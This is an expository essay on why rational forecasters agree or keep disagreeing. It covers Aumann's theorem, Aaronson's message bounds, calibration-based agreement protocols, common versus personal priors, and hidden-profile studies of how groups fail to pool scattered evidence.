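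People in such exchanges can look stubborn. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that, for any number of steps, there is an example in which both people repeat the same conflicting numbers until the last step and then agree. In 2023 they showed that almost any finite list of alternating opinions could be the start of a conversation between two perfectly rational people. In one of their examples, each person says 25% twice, and then both say 75%. The only exceptions are lists in which someone claims certainty and the next speaker does not immediately agree.

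So a transcript of numbers can almost never prove that the speakers were irrational. This does not make long disagreements likely, though, because the proof relies on a set of states and a prior chosen to fit each transcript.

### How long agreement takes

Computer scientist Scott Aaronson suspected that ideal reasoners might need an absurdly long conversation to agree, which would explain why real people don't. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, proved the opposite. Two people who take turns stating their estimates will be within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

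1/(δε²) messages.

| Largest gap between them (ε) | Probability of getting that close (1 − δ) | Messages needed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 75% | 64 |
| 10 points | 90% | 1,000 |
| 5 points | 95% | 8,000 |
| 1 point | 99% | 1,000,000 |

The formula does not depend on how much the two people know, so two historians who have read widely need no more messages than two people who have each read one article.

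The proof tracks the square of each person's estimate, averaged over all the states that the prior allows. New information spreads estimates towards 0 and 1, so this average never falls. As long as the two people differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average by at least δε². The average cannot exceed 1, so they must come close to agreement after a limited number of messages.

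An exact estimate could have endless decimal places, so a single message could carry a lot of information. Aaronson therefore analyses a version in which each person says only whether their estimate is "high", "low" or "medium" compared with that of an outsider who has heard the conversation but has no private evidence. Each message then takes two bits. The number of messages needed is still of the order of 1/(δε²), although the constant in his proof is 3,072. For a fixed probability of success, 1/ε² bits are therefore enough, up to a constant factor. With more people, the number of messages grows in proportion to the size of the group, and also depends on how many intermediaries lie between its members.

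Stating one's estimate is sometimes a slow way to reach agreement. Aaronson constructs cases in which every announcement settles one disagreement and creates another, so the exchange takes almost 1/ε² messages, although a different protocol needs only two.

Aaronson also describes how strange such a conversation would look. Suppose Bob gives a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice answers 90%. Most people in Alice's place would expect Bob to go up to perhaps 10% or 15%, but according to Aaronson, she should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average.

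Strictly, this is an average over all the situations in which Alice would have said 90%, and she may know more than others can infer from her number. In the card game, Ines would open with 1/3 on any card from 1 to 6. Tomas would answer 1/2 on four of those cards and 0 on the other two, which averages 1/3. But Ines can see that the card is a 1, 2 or 3, so she knows he will answer 1/2. The rule holds for someone who has heard only her number, and for Ines if all her evidence can be inferred from her number. A listener with no private evidence can therefore never predict the direction in which the next speaker will disagree. Aaronson observes that real opponents generally don't enter an argument expecting to convince or to be convinced.

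The bound covers only the number of messages. It leaves out the computation needed to produce them, and a perfect Bayesian would have to handle a prior over an astronomical number of states. Aaronson shows that people with limited computing power can imitate the conversation perfect Bayesians would have so well that no referee could tell the difference, in a time that does not depend on how much they know. But he acknowledges that this is not practical, because the time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and that expression equals a billion when ε and δ are both 0.1.

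The bound is also less useful for rare events, because it measures the gap in percentage points. Two people who give a catastrophe probabilities of 0.001% and 4% already "agree" to within 5 points. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) extends the result to other measures of distance, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, under which 0.00000001% and 1% count as a large disagreement. With a suitably modified protocol, the number of bits they must exchange still does not depend on how much the two people know.

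### Agreement without accuracy

Alice and Bob each flipped a coin in private, and both gave a 50% chance that the results differed. They satisfy every premise of Aumann's theorem. Each knew that the other would say 50% whatever the coins showed, so their posteriors were common knowledge from the start. They could repeat 50% to each other forever without learning anything about the other's coin, even though sharing their results would tell them whether the coins differed.

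In 1982, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis distinguished the agreement people reach by exchanging posteriors from the agreement they would reach by exchanging evidence, and proved that the two can differ. They also showed that such cases are rare in a mathematical sense, because with probability 1 the first exchange of posteriors takes both people to the answer that all their evidence supports.

The LessWrong post illustrates both results with dice. Two people each roll a fair die in private and estimate the probability that their rolls match. Each says 1/6 whatever they rolled, so neither learns anything from the other's answer. If the dice are slightly uneven, with each face having a different chance between 16.4% and 17.0%, each roll leads to a different posterior, and someone who says 17.0% reveals what they rolled.

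This fix works only if people state and interpret their posteriors to a tenth of a percentage point. If they rounded to the nearest 5%, both would say 15% on every roll and be stuck again. So the failures are rare among ideal reasoners with unlimited precision, but that is little evidence of how often people who give round numbers will have them.

Another example in the post, closer to ordinary forecasting, shows that even perfect reasoners can fail to work out from numbers alone how much of their evidence overlaps. A coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and it lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. It is flipped twice, and Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the two flips, chosen separately at random. Both see heads, and both say there is a 90% chance that the coin favours heads. They already agree, but Abigail's 90% still gives Benjamin new information, because it may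 come from a flip he did not see. The same is true for her, so both go up to 94%. They stay there, even though the right answer is 90% if they saw the same flip and 99% if they saw different ones. Either of them could settle it by saying "I saw the first flip".

### When agreement does combine the evidence

The two private coins are *complements*: each is useless without the other. Frongillo and colleagues prove that agreement implies accuracy when pieces of evidence are *substitutes*, meaning each is less useful to someone who already has the other. Accuracy here is closeness to the estimate that both people's evidence would support together, not to the event's actual outcome.

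They measure the value of a piece of evidence by how much it reduces the expected squared error of an estimate. Their condition, which they call *rectangle substitutes*, is that

value of Alice's evidence to someone who has Bob's ≤ value of Alice's evidence to someone who does not.

The name comes from a table with one row for each thing Alice might have seen and one column for each thing Bob might have seen. Each message from Alice eliminates some rows and each message from Bob eliminates some columns, so the remaining possibilities always form a rectangle. The inequality must hold within every such rectangle, and therefore at every stage of any conversation.

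The two coins fail this test. Someone who knows neither coin says 50% and has an expected squared error of 1/4. Learning Alice's coin does not reduce this error, but it reduces the error from 1/4 to 0 for someone who already knows Bob's coin. Abigail and Benjamin's evidence also fails the test, because knowing which flip Abigail saw is useful only to someone who knows which one Benjamin saw.

A short argument shows why the condition works when agreement is exact. Suppose it has become common knowledge that Alice and Bob both hold 70%. By the reasoning in Aumann's proof, an outsider who heard the whole conversation also holds 70%. He would still hold 70% if he learned exactly what Alice had seen, so her remaining evidence would not improve his estimate. Under the substitutes condition, it cannot improve Bob's estimate more than the outsider's, so it would not improve Bob's either. Bob's 70%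 is therefore the estimate that all the evidence supports. Frongillo and colleagues prove that, under the same condition, people who nearly agree are nearly accurate.

Kong and Schoenebeck reach a similar conclusion from a condition that is easier to recognise. They require the private evidence to be independent given the outcome, which is also what makes log odds add up. They measure the value of a person's evidence by how much it would reduce uncertainty about the event, given everything already said in public. Once n people approximately agree, each person's unshared evidence is worth at most a small amount ε. Because of this independence, the combined unshared evidence is worth at most the sum of the separate values, or nε.

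Ines's satellite pictures and Tomas's advertisement meet this condition, which is why they can reach 72.7% by exchanging numbers. Exchanging numbers might not be enough if Tomas had noticed that a temporary truce does not count and Ines had heard that the delegations were discussing only a temporary truce. Either fact alone might barely change a forecast, so their numbers would reveal little about it, but together they make a qualifying ceasefire very unlikely. Forecasters rarely know in advance whether their evidence consists of substitutes or complements, so even people who could draw every possible inference from a number have good reason to exchange the evidence itself.

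### Calibration instead of perfect rationality

No real forecaster has a prior over all possible states of the world, let alone one identical to a colleague's. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) ask how much of the theory still holds without such a prior. In their main example, a doctor and a machine-learning model see a new patient every day. The model has learned from far more patients, but the doctor notices things that are hard to encode, such as how a patient reacts to touch. They take turns stating a prediction until their predictions are within ε of each other. Then they find out what was wrong with the patient, and the next day they start again.

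Collina and colleagues replace Bayesian rationality with *conversation calibration*. On the days when the model says 60% and the doctor then answers 40%, about 40% of the patients must turn out to have the disease. To pass the test, the doctor's answers must match the outcomes in this way for every pair of numbers in every round. The model must pass the corresponding test against the doctor's previous answer. Neither has to account for the whole conversation, as a Bayesian would, so the test involves a manageable number of cases.

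If both sides are calibrated in this way, then over a long enough series of days, they agree within ε after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. This is the same bound as Aaronson's, but it does not require a common prior.

The example of the doctor and the model shows why disagreement cannot last. If 40% of the patients in that group have the disease, the model's prediction of 60% has an average squared error of 0.28, and the doctor's prediction of 40% has an average squared error of 0.24. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the 20-point gap between the predictions. Whenever one side is calibrated and disagrees with the other, its new prediction is more accurate than the one it responds to. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so this can happen only a limited number of times. Because each of these steps reduces the error, the final predictions are more accurate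 than either side's first ones, and longer conversations bring larger gains.

In another version of the protocol, each side names only the treatment it thinks best, so the doctor doesn't have to state a probability. They agree within about 1/(εδ) rounds. The results also extend to larger groups if one member is calibrated against each of the others and each of them is calibrated against that member.

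Any predictive model can be efficiently converted into one that satisfies the condition, whoever its partner is. A Bayesian with a correct prior satisfies it automatically, so the condition is weaker than Aumann's premises.

Later papers examine how useful such agreement is. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) introduces a stricter test called *conversation swap regret*. Roughly, a forecaster passes if no rule from a chosen class would have predicted much better on days with similar exchanges. If the class includes rules that always predict the same number, passing implies conversation calibration. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) proves a minimum payoff for people who exchange opinions until they reach a lasting agreement about what to do. The proof compares them with a scheme that divides the table of everything they might have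 observed into rectangles and assigns one action to each rectangle.

Collina and colleagues avoid assuming a common prior by relying on a track record. The doctor and the model receive the right answer every evening, and the guarantee applies to a long series of patients rather than to each one. For a single question, they prove the guarantee only for Bayesians who share a correct prior. Forecasters who answer hundreds of questions a year could in principle check whether they are calibrated in this sense, but people who disagree about a catastrophe this century have no such series of outcomes.

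## Why real forecasters may rationally keep disagreeing

Suppose Ines and Tomas have discussed the ceasefire for a week and still give 57% and 40%. Then at least one premise of Aumann's theorem must fail to hold for them. They may have different priors, one of them may not be updating as a Bayesian would, or their probabilities may not be common knowledge. Only the failure to update as a Bayesian is clearly a mistake, and we can't tell from the disagreement alone which premise has failed.

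### Does rationality require a common prior?

In Leonard Savage's 1954 decision theory, each person has her own utilities, which represent what she wants, and her own probabilities, which represent what she expects. The theory derives both separately for each person and doesn't require two people's probabilities to match. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asks why economists accepted personal utilities but not personal probabilities. If Tomas can rationally prefer tea to coffee, perhaps he can also rationally start from a 28% chance of a ceasefire while Ines starts from 10%.

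Morris also mentions an argument from experience. People who seem rational disagree in public all the time, which the theorem rules out if they have a common prior. Economists who assume a common prior will therefore fail to explain an important feature of the world.

Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, replies that a common prior isn't enough to rule out such disagreements. The proof also needs people to have common knowledge of which prior they share, and that everyone updates on it correctly and only on truths. Lederman gives six examples in which people share a prior and have common knowledge of each other's probabilities, but disagree. The usual argument for a common prior, that rational people with the same evidence should have the same beliefs, gives no reason to think they know what that prior is.

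In the ceasefire example, Ines could infer from Tomas's 40% that he had seen the advertisement for monitors only because she knew he had started from 10%. If she didn't know that, he could equally have started from 28% and found no advertisement. She should move from 57% up to 72.7% if he saw the advertisement, and down to 43% if he found none. If his forecast leaves her exactly as unsure as before whether he saw it, she should stay at 57%, even if he actually started from 10%.

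One argument against letting people start from any prior they like is that almost every belief would then be rational, because the evidence in most disputes is compatible with many conclusions (Cowen and Hanson 2004, *Are Disagreements Honest?*). Most people already expect a single person to keep the same prior over time. If Ines changed her forecast overnight without having learned or forgotten anything, they would call her inconsistent. Anyone who accepts this requirement for one person needs a reason not to require two people to share a prior.

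### Where priors come from

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, asks people to consider how they came to have their priors. He imagines a *pre-prior*, which represents what someone would believe before knowing which prior she or anyone else would receive. His *pre-rationality* condition is that

pre-prior probability of an event, given everyone's priors = her own prior probability of the event.

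A forecaster should be able to treat her prior as if she had reached it by learning that nature had given it to her.

Suppose a gene makes people optimistic about peace. Carriers start from a 28% chance of a ceasefire and everyone else from 10%, and a brother and sister each have an even chance of inheriting the gene. Under pre-rationality, the sister would have to believe that ceasefires are more likely in the situations where she inherits it. But which genes she inherits has nothing to do with a war decades later, so the chance of a ceasefire must be the same either way, and the two priors cannot both be pre-rational. Hanson needs to assume only that each sibling thinks nature could as easily have swapped their priors, whatever happens in the war. The siblings can have different pre-priors.

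His own example is two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. To keep their different priors, each must believe that their own prior varies with the size of the universe and that the other's does so only to the extent that it varies with their own. Upbringing doesn't easily justify such a belief either. A child who is better at picking out what is reliable in the surrounding culture has better information, not a better prior. Aaronson similarly argues that whatever first made two people differ, whether a career, a friend or a kindergarten teacher, they had the same prior before it happened, so their later difference comes from different experience.

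The forum post *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Prerationality* includes the objection that a person who had instead been born in the Dark Ages would have had much less rational beliefs, and that it seems more natural to call this alternative self mistaken than to say it had updated on different data. Hanson replies that such a person is not pre-rational by his definition, but that his argument is about people who are not crazy and who commonly believe this of each other. Another post, *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, recommends Hanson's paper but calls its idea "not clearly right".

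The objection has some force, because the condition has to hold even for priors that a person could have received but didn't. Someone who thinks some of those priors would have been defective can reject the condition. But she then needs a reason to think hers isn't defective too, which is close to what Hanson was asking for. The condition also implies that the siblings can't both keep their estimates of 28% and 10%, but it doesn't determine which number they should adopt.

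For working forecasters, a prior is often just a choice of which past cases to compare with the current one. Ines's 10% came from a set of comparable wars. Tomas might count only wars with a foreign mediator and get 28%. People can defend or criticise such a choice with reasons, so a disagreement about priors in this looser sense is at least partly open to argument.

### Are lasting disagreements honest?

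Cowen and Hanson ask whether people live up to their own standards, leaving aside which priors are rational. They call a disagreement dishonest if it arises mainly because people systematically violate the standards of rationality they apply to others. This doesn't require lying, and most people in such disagreements sincerely believe what they say.

Cowen and Hanson argue that people keep disagreeing because they have *self-favouring priors*. Each person's first opinion depends partly on accidents such as their mood or how they first heard the question. Most people also believe, without much evidence, that they reason better than others, so they don't correct for these accidents when they meet someone who disagrees. Cowen and Hanson cite surveys in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and almost half of sociologists expected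 to become one of the top ten in their field. Someone with a self-favouring prior may even accept that, in his opponent's place, he would have thought the opponent reasoned better. Yet people readily criticise this kind of bias in a judge or a manager. Cowen and Hanson conclude that most people are not fundamentally seeking the truth, although they acknowledge that self-confidence has other uses, such as keeping a scientist working on an unlikely project.

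Cowen and Hanson also estimate how many people could be free of this fault. They call people *meta-rational* if they seek the truth and would not hold self-favouring disagreements with each other. If a fraction f of N people are meta-rational and everyone has C long conversations with random partners, about f²CN/2 pairs should have stopped disagreeing in this way. With two billion people, 100 conversations each and one meta-rational person in 10,000, that makes 1,000 pairs. Cowen and Hanson know of none, apart from some relationships between cult members or fans, and infer that such people are either extremely rare or unable to recognise one another. They call these calculations crude. A thousand pairs among two billion people would be easy to miss, so not knowing of any is weak evidence for their conclusion.

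The people in Lederman's examples disagree without favouring themselves, which weakens the inference from lasting disagreement to dishonesty. John Bullock, who studied Bayesian models of how citizens learn, goes further and concludes that disagreement among partisans is never clear evidence of bias. The surveys are better evidence for Cowen and Hanson because they show overconfidence directly, but they don't show how much of any particular disagreement overconfidence explains. A forecaster would also find the argument hard to apply to herself, because Cowen and Hanson suggest disagreeing only with people who show more signs of self-deception than she does, but warn that self-deceivers will pick whichever signs favour them.

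### Unlimited evidence without agreement

In the standard model, two people with different priors who watch the same endless series of signals end up agreeing, provided they know how common each signal is in each possible state of the world. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that even a tiny doubt about those frequencies can prevent them from agreeing.

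Suppose Ines and Tomas want to know whether a negotiator sincerely wants a deal. Ines initially puts the probability at 1/3 and Tomas at 2/3. Every day they both read an official bulletin that is either hopeful or gloomy. Ines is 99% sure that the long-run share of hopeful bulletins will be within half a point of 70% if he is sincere, and within half a point of 30% if he isn't. Tomas is just as sure that it will be within half a point of 72% if he is sincere, and of 28% if he isn't. Each leaves a 1% chance that the bulletins are unrelated to the negotiator's intentions, in which case any share is equally likely. In fact, 70% of the bulletins are hopeful.

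| Bulletins read | Ines | Tomas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 67% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.98% | 67% |

After 100 bulletins, nobody can tell 70% from 72%, so Ines and Tomas are both nearly certain that the negotiator is sincere. After a million, the share of hopeful bulletins is exactly what Ines expected from a sincere negotiator, but Tomas can see that it fits neither of his predictions. He decides that the bulletins are uninformative and returns to his original estimate of whether the negotiator is sincere. Both now expect 70% of future bulletins to be hopeful, and they disagree only about whether this is evidence of sincerity. At the outset, each was nearly certain of learning the truth and nearly certain that the other would not.

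People often start to doubt the source of evidence when the evidence becomes too good, though this may look like stubbornness. Acemoglu and colleagues observe that nuclear residue at three sites in a country would seem to prove that it had a secret weapons programme. If inspectors found residue everywhere, they would start to doubt their instruments.

The result depends on how people's doubts are distributed. In the main class of cases that Acemoglu and colleagues analyse, agreement fails if the probability of surprising frequencies falls off slowly, but holds if it falls off quickly, as in a normal distribution. They also prove that beliefs stay close together for a long intermediate period, as they do here after 100 bulletins. Forecasters of a ceasefire by December will never read a million bulletins, so the result does more to undermine the idea that long experience must eventually give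 everyone the same prior than to explain why two people disagree this week.

### How one report can move two people apart

Forecasters can also diverge after a single report. Suppose Ines and Tomas both give a ceasefire 40%, and then read that one army is sending fresh troops to the front. This could mean two things. If the deal would freeze the front line where it is, an army has a reason to seize ground just before signing. If the deal would restore the old border, there is little point in doing so, and fresh troops suggest that the army expects to keep fighting. Ines and Tomas agree on how likely the troop movement would be in each case:

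| | If a signing follows | If none follows | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal freezes the front line | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| Deal restores the old border | 20% | 40% | 0.5 |

Ines and Tomas differ only about the terms of the deal, which we assume don't affect the chance of a signing. Ines is 90% sure the deal freezes the line, so for her the report has probability 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% if a signing follows and 40% if not. The likelihood ratio is 1.85, and she raises her forecast to 55%. Tomas is 90% sure the deal restores the border, so his ratio is 0.65, and he lowers his forecast to 30%. Both read the same report and applied Bayes' rule correctly, but their forecasts are now 25 points apart.

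Disagreement about a source's reliability can have the same effect. If Ines thinks a spokesman usually tells the truth and Tomas thinks he usually says the opposite, every optimistic statement will push them further apart. If Tomas thought the spokesman talked at random, Tomas would ignore his statements. The two forecasters move in opposite directions only if Tomas thinks optimistic statements are more likely when no signing is coming than when one is.

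Aaronson notes that a common prior would remove many such differences, since forecasters would start with the same probabilities for every way of interpreting a piece of evidence. Ines and Tomas could then disagree about the terms of the deal only because they had seen different evidence, and an honest exchange could fix that. If they still disagree about the terms after sharing all their evidence, they have different priors or at least one of them has made a mistake.

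### Doubting the other person's number

Even people with a common prior need some reason to trust each other's forecasts. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) points out that it can be difficult to make everyone's honest estimates common knowledge. Ines might suspect that Tomas gives low forecasts because his employer prefers them, or because everyone in his political circle gives low forecasts too. She might also wonder why she is hearing from him. If a newspaper asks fifty analysts and quotes the gloomiest, readers learn little from his forecast about what analysts in general think.

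An impressive result can be almost worthless as evidence if it was selected from many. *How much can we learn from other people's guesses* describes a hypothetical study in which people whose third-grade teacher was called Margaret earn $1,000 a year more, with a p-value of 0.001. This might be worth knowing if the researchers had tested only that name, but if they had tested 10,000 associations, about ten would have looked this strong by chance.

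In the ceasefire example, suppose Ines and Tomas are both honest, but each thinks the other might have given the same number whatever they had seen. They exchange their forecasts of 57% and 40% once, without giving reasons.

| Chance that the other's number is empty | Ines afterwards | Tomas afterwards | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0 points |
| 5% | 71% | 68% | 3 points |
| 50% | 62% | 48% | 14 points |
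| 90% | 58% | 41% | 17 points |

A slight suspicion leaves little disagreement. Cowen and Hanson argue more generally that people who think such problems are unlikely should differ only by a correspondingly small amount. But when the suspicion reaches 50%, most of the original 17-point gap remains, although neither forecaster has done anything wrong.

Talking for longer can help. Someone who only repeats the party line would stay at 40%, so when Tomas moves to 48%, Ines has some reason to believe he is answering honestly. But if he knows she judges him this way, he can change his number just to seem honest. Evidence she can check herself, such as the advertisement, requires less trust in him than his number does.

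If people are pushing an agenda, neither a compromise nor an average will fix the problem. According to *Disagreement Comes from the Dark World*, techniques for resolving personal conflicts may well end the dispute, but they do so by giving each side more of what it wants, which has no systematic connection with the truth. A simple average also rewards exaggeration. If Ines says 40% and Tomas wants the average to be 20%, he can say 0%.

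### Four sources of a gap

| Source of the gap | Could discussion close it? | Is averaging a sensible substitute? |
|---|---|---|
| Different evidence | Usually, if people share the evidence and trust it | No, because it dilutes what only some of them know |
| Different priors | Only if someone changes their starting point | Yes, if there is no reason to prefer either prior |
| Different views of what the evidence means | Often, if they can find and settle the underlying question | As a stopgap while the question is open |
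| Errors of reasoning | Often, if someone can point out the error | Yes for small independent errors, no for shared or gross ones |

Averaging does worst compared with talking when forecasters have *different evidence*, as in the original ceasefire forecast. But Bostrom and colleagues observe that decision-makers often still disagree about a project after thorough briefings and joint deliberation. Something other than different evidence must therefore cause at least part of their disagreement.

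*Different priors* remain after forecasters exchange evidence, but they matter less as the evidence gets stronger. If one forecaster starts at 10% and another at 28%, and they agree on evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100, they end at 92% and 97%. The gap in log odds does not change, but the gap in percentage points shrinks from 18 to about 6. When the evidence is weak, as it often is for events without close precedents, most of the original gap remains. An average is then a reasonable compromise between the two starting points, and Hanson's argument gives each forecaster a reason not to insist on her own prior.

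*Different views of what the evidence means* are hard to detect from the forecasts alone, and more reports of the same kind can make the disagreement worse. If Ines and Tomas explain why the troop movement pushed them in opposite directions, they will find that their disagreement depends on what the terms of the deal are. A question like this, whose answer would change someone's view of the dispute, is called a *crux*. If they can get the draft agreement, both will move to 57% or both to 25%. Until then, their forecasts average 43%, close to the 45% someone would give if they thought both versions of the deal equally likely.

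*Errors of reasoning* include arithmetic slips, misread questions and the chance effects of mood and framing that Cowen and Hanson describe. They recommend averaging over as many states of mind as possible, including other people's, because nobody knows which is most reliable. They also report Hanson's result about people who can't calculate perfectly but want to come as close as they can to a perfect Bayesian's estimates. Roughly, if such people make a few simple calculations and would not knowingly disagree about quantities that are the same in every possible world, such as a digit of pi, then they cannot knowingly disagree about matters of fact either. Private information is irrelevant to a digit of pi, so people can disagree about it only because of how they think. Information alone therefore can't explain a lasting disagreement between such people.

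Most real disagreements probably have several of these sources at once. Ines and Tomas can begin to separate them by sharing all their evidence. Each can then say what they would have forecast without any of it and how far each item moved them. If their starting points differ, they can compare the wars they had in mind. If the troop movement raised one forecast and lowered the other, they should look for the draft agreement. If their starting points and likelihood ratios match but their final numbers don't, one of them made an arithmetic mistake.

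## Hidden profiles: when the decisive evidence is scattered

Ines and Tomas can only work out why they disagree if each tells the other everything relevant. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested whether groups do this, mostly with problems called *hidden profiles*. In a hidden profile, the evidence every member has points to one answer, but the group's combined evidence points to another, so the members may agree from the start and still be wrong.

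### Three forecasters who agree on the wrong answer

Suppose a bank asks Ines, Tomas and a third forecaster, Marta, whether a parliament will pass its budget before the summer recess. Such budgets pass half the time, so the prior is 50%. All three have read that the government has lost its majority, which has a likelihood ratio of 1/4. Each also has one private piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Ines knows that a small opposition party plans to abstain, Tomas knows that the finance ministry has printed the new tax forms, and Marta knows that the leader of the rebels has accepted a cabinet post. We assume these pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome.

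| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence only | 0.25 | 20% |
| Shared evidence and one private item | 0.75 | 42.9% |
| Shared evidence and two private items | 2.25 | 69.2% |
| All the evidence | 6.75 | 87.1% |

Each forecaster says 42.9%, so the linear pool, the median and the geometric pool are all 42.9%. Extremizing with an *a* of 2.43 makes the answer worse by lowering it to 33.2%. Moving the forecast away from the true prior, as in the ceasefire example, doesn't help because that prior is 50%.

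Pivoting doesn't help either if the forecasters don't know which of their evidence is private, because each then predicts that the others will also say 42.9%. They can solve the problem dependably by exchanging their evidence. If Ines mentions the abstention, that alone raises Tomas's and Marta's forecasts from 42.9% to 69.2%, although hers stays at 42.9% until one of them tells her something new.

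Voting has the same problem. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* describes three people who must decide whether a suspect is guilty. They all know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. All three lean towards "guilty", so a formula that weights their votes by confidence also returns "guilty". If they shared what they knew, they would see that three of the five facts are exonerating.

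### The student election experiment

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked students at Miami University to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Each student read descriptions of the candidates, stated a preference in private and then discussed the choice in a group of four.

Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral ones and four bad ones. B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad. The four members of every group had all of this information between them. In some groups, each member read all of it. In others, each member read only two of A's good points but all four of his bad ones. In one version, members also read all four of B's good points and only one of his bad ones. In another, half the group read descriptions that favoured B and half read descriptions that favoured C.

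| What each member read | Members who preferred A before discussion | Members who preferred A after discussion | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% of 18 |
| Part, favouring B | 25% | 20% | 24% of 21 |
| Part, favouring B or C | 21% | 17% | 12% of 17 |

If the groups had pooled their information fully, the three rows would have ended up about the same. But only 18% of the 38 groups with scattered information chose A, and discussion slightly reduced support for him. All seven groups that chose him included at least two members who had preferred him before the discussion.

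Stasser and Titus had warned the students that others in the group might have different information. They also asked the students to write down what they remembered, both before and after the discussion. In the groups with scattered information, the students should have learned about the winner's bad points from each other, but after the discussion they mostly remembered more of his good points, which they had already read.

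Candidate A was the best only according to other students' ratings, and a third of the people who read everything preferred someone else before discussion. The students also had to return the descriptions and talk from memory, unlike forecasters who can keep their notes. The comparison between groups is still fair because these conditions were the same for all groups.

### Why discussion favours what everyone knows

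Shared evidence has a simple numerical advantage. If n people know something, and each independently mentions it with probability q, it comes up with probability

1 − (1−q)ⁿ

Suppose q is 30% and each member has one private item.

| Group size | A given shared item comes up | A given private item comes up | Every private item comes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66% | 30% | 2.7% |
| 6 | 88% | 30% | 0.07% |
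| 12 | 99% | 30% | Less than 0.0001% |

So private evidence can stay out of a discussion even if nobody is trying to hide it. In Stasser and Titus's version of this idea, the *biased sampling model*, people are also more likely to mention evidence that supports their current preference, both because they remember it more easily and because others expect them to argue for their own side. Ines, Tomas and Marta all lean against the budget passing. If each has a 50% chance of mentioning the lost majority but only a 20% chance of mentioning their own favourable item, the lost majority comes up 87.5% of the time. All three private items come up together less than 1% of the time, and about half the time none of them does.

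Shared evidence also has an advantage once someone mentions it, because others can confirm it. When Marta brings up the lost majority, Ines and Tomas can say they read the same thing. Nobody can vouch for what Tomas says about the tax forms, so the others may doubt it and he may drop the subject. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* notes that groups both mention and repeat shared arguments more often. Repetition does harm if people treat it as new evidence. Suppose all three private items come up, but Marta counts the lost majority three times because three people mentioned it. Her odds are then 27/64, so her forecast is 29.7% instead of 87.1%.

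In *Wiser*, Sunstein and Hastie call the excessive influence of shared information the *common-knowledge effect*. Their use of "common knowledge" is looser than Aumann's because it requires only that everyone has the information, not that they know the others have it too.

First opinions can lead people to the wrong choice even when they see all the evidence. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, gave people part of the information about some job candidates and then had them read the record of a discussion in which every fact came up. The readers faced no group pressure, yet they hardly ever found the best candidate. They judged each new fact by how well it fitted the preference they had already formed.

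### How much groups lose

In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies, Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups whose information was divided among members were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone had all the information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. A success rate of 80% with full information would fall to 33% if this is a ratio of odds, or to 10% if it is a ratio of probabilities. Larger groups typically talked for longer, and more of their discussion was about information that every member already had.

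Discussing shared information seems to do little to improve a group's decisions. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on shared information than on unshared information, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

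*Information Sharing and Team Performance*, an earlier meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, examined sharing more broadly, across 72 studies and 4,795 groups. It found that teams that shared more information performed better in every type of task it compared. But teams shared less when their members had less knowledge in common, which is when they had most to tell each other. Many of the studies measured how much teams shared rather than varying it experimentally, so part of the link with performance may exist because better teams also talk more.

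Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) report a similar result with people in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. They recruited 96 people online and put them in groups of four. In one of the tasks, they had to choose where to evacuate a village, and each person had one fact that the others lacked. A 15-minute chat raised the share of correct answers from 12.5% to 38.5%. People who had all the facts from the start were right 60.4% of the time before any discussion. The chat therefore closed a little over half of the accuracy gap between people with scattered information and people with all of it.

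### Remedies tested on people

A group can fail because it discusses too little of its evidence or because it discusses and judges the evidence in a biased way. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch argue in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* that a group has to avoid both problems. Most remedies deal mainly with one of them.

*Assigning known expertise* helps bring the evidence out. If the others know that Marta follows the rebels, they can ask her about them, and they have a reason to believe her answer. According to *Improving deliberation*, Stasser and colleagues found in 1995 that groups brought out more unshared information when they were told who their experts were. The organiser has to know who is likely to have what information, which is easier with specialists than with generalists who all read the news.

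*Listing evidence in writing* takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to know who the experts are. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a blog summary of a 2004 review, reports that people who try to recall the relevant information before a meeting are more likely to mention facts that only they know. However, the students in the election experiment also wrote down what they remembered just before their discussions, though they kept their lists to themselves, and most of their groups still failed. Circulating the lists, as some procedures with anonymous written rounds do, probably helps more.

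*Delaying the first vote* should stop people from publicly committing to a view that they then defend, but they can still form one in private. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's participants were not defending a position in front of a group, and most still got the answer wrong, so a later vote would probably solve only part of the problem. Methods that ask for a private forecast before any discussion keep the first forecasts independent, but they also give every participant an opinion to protect.

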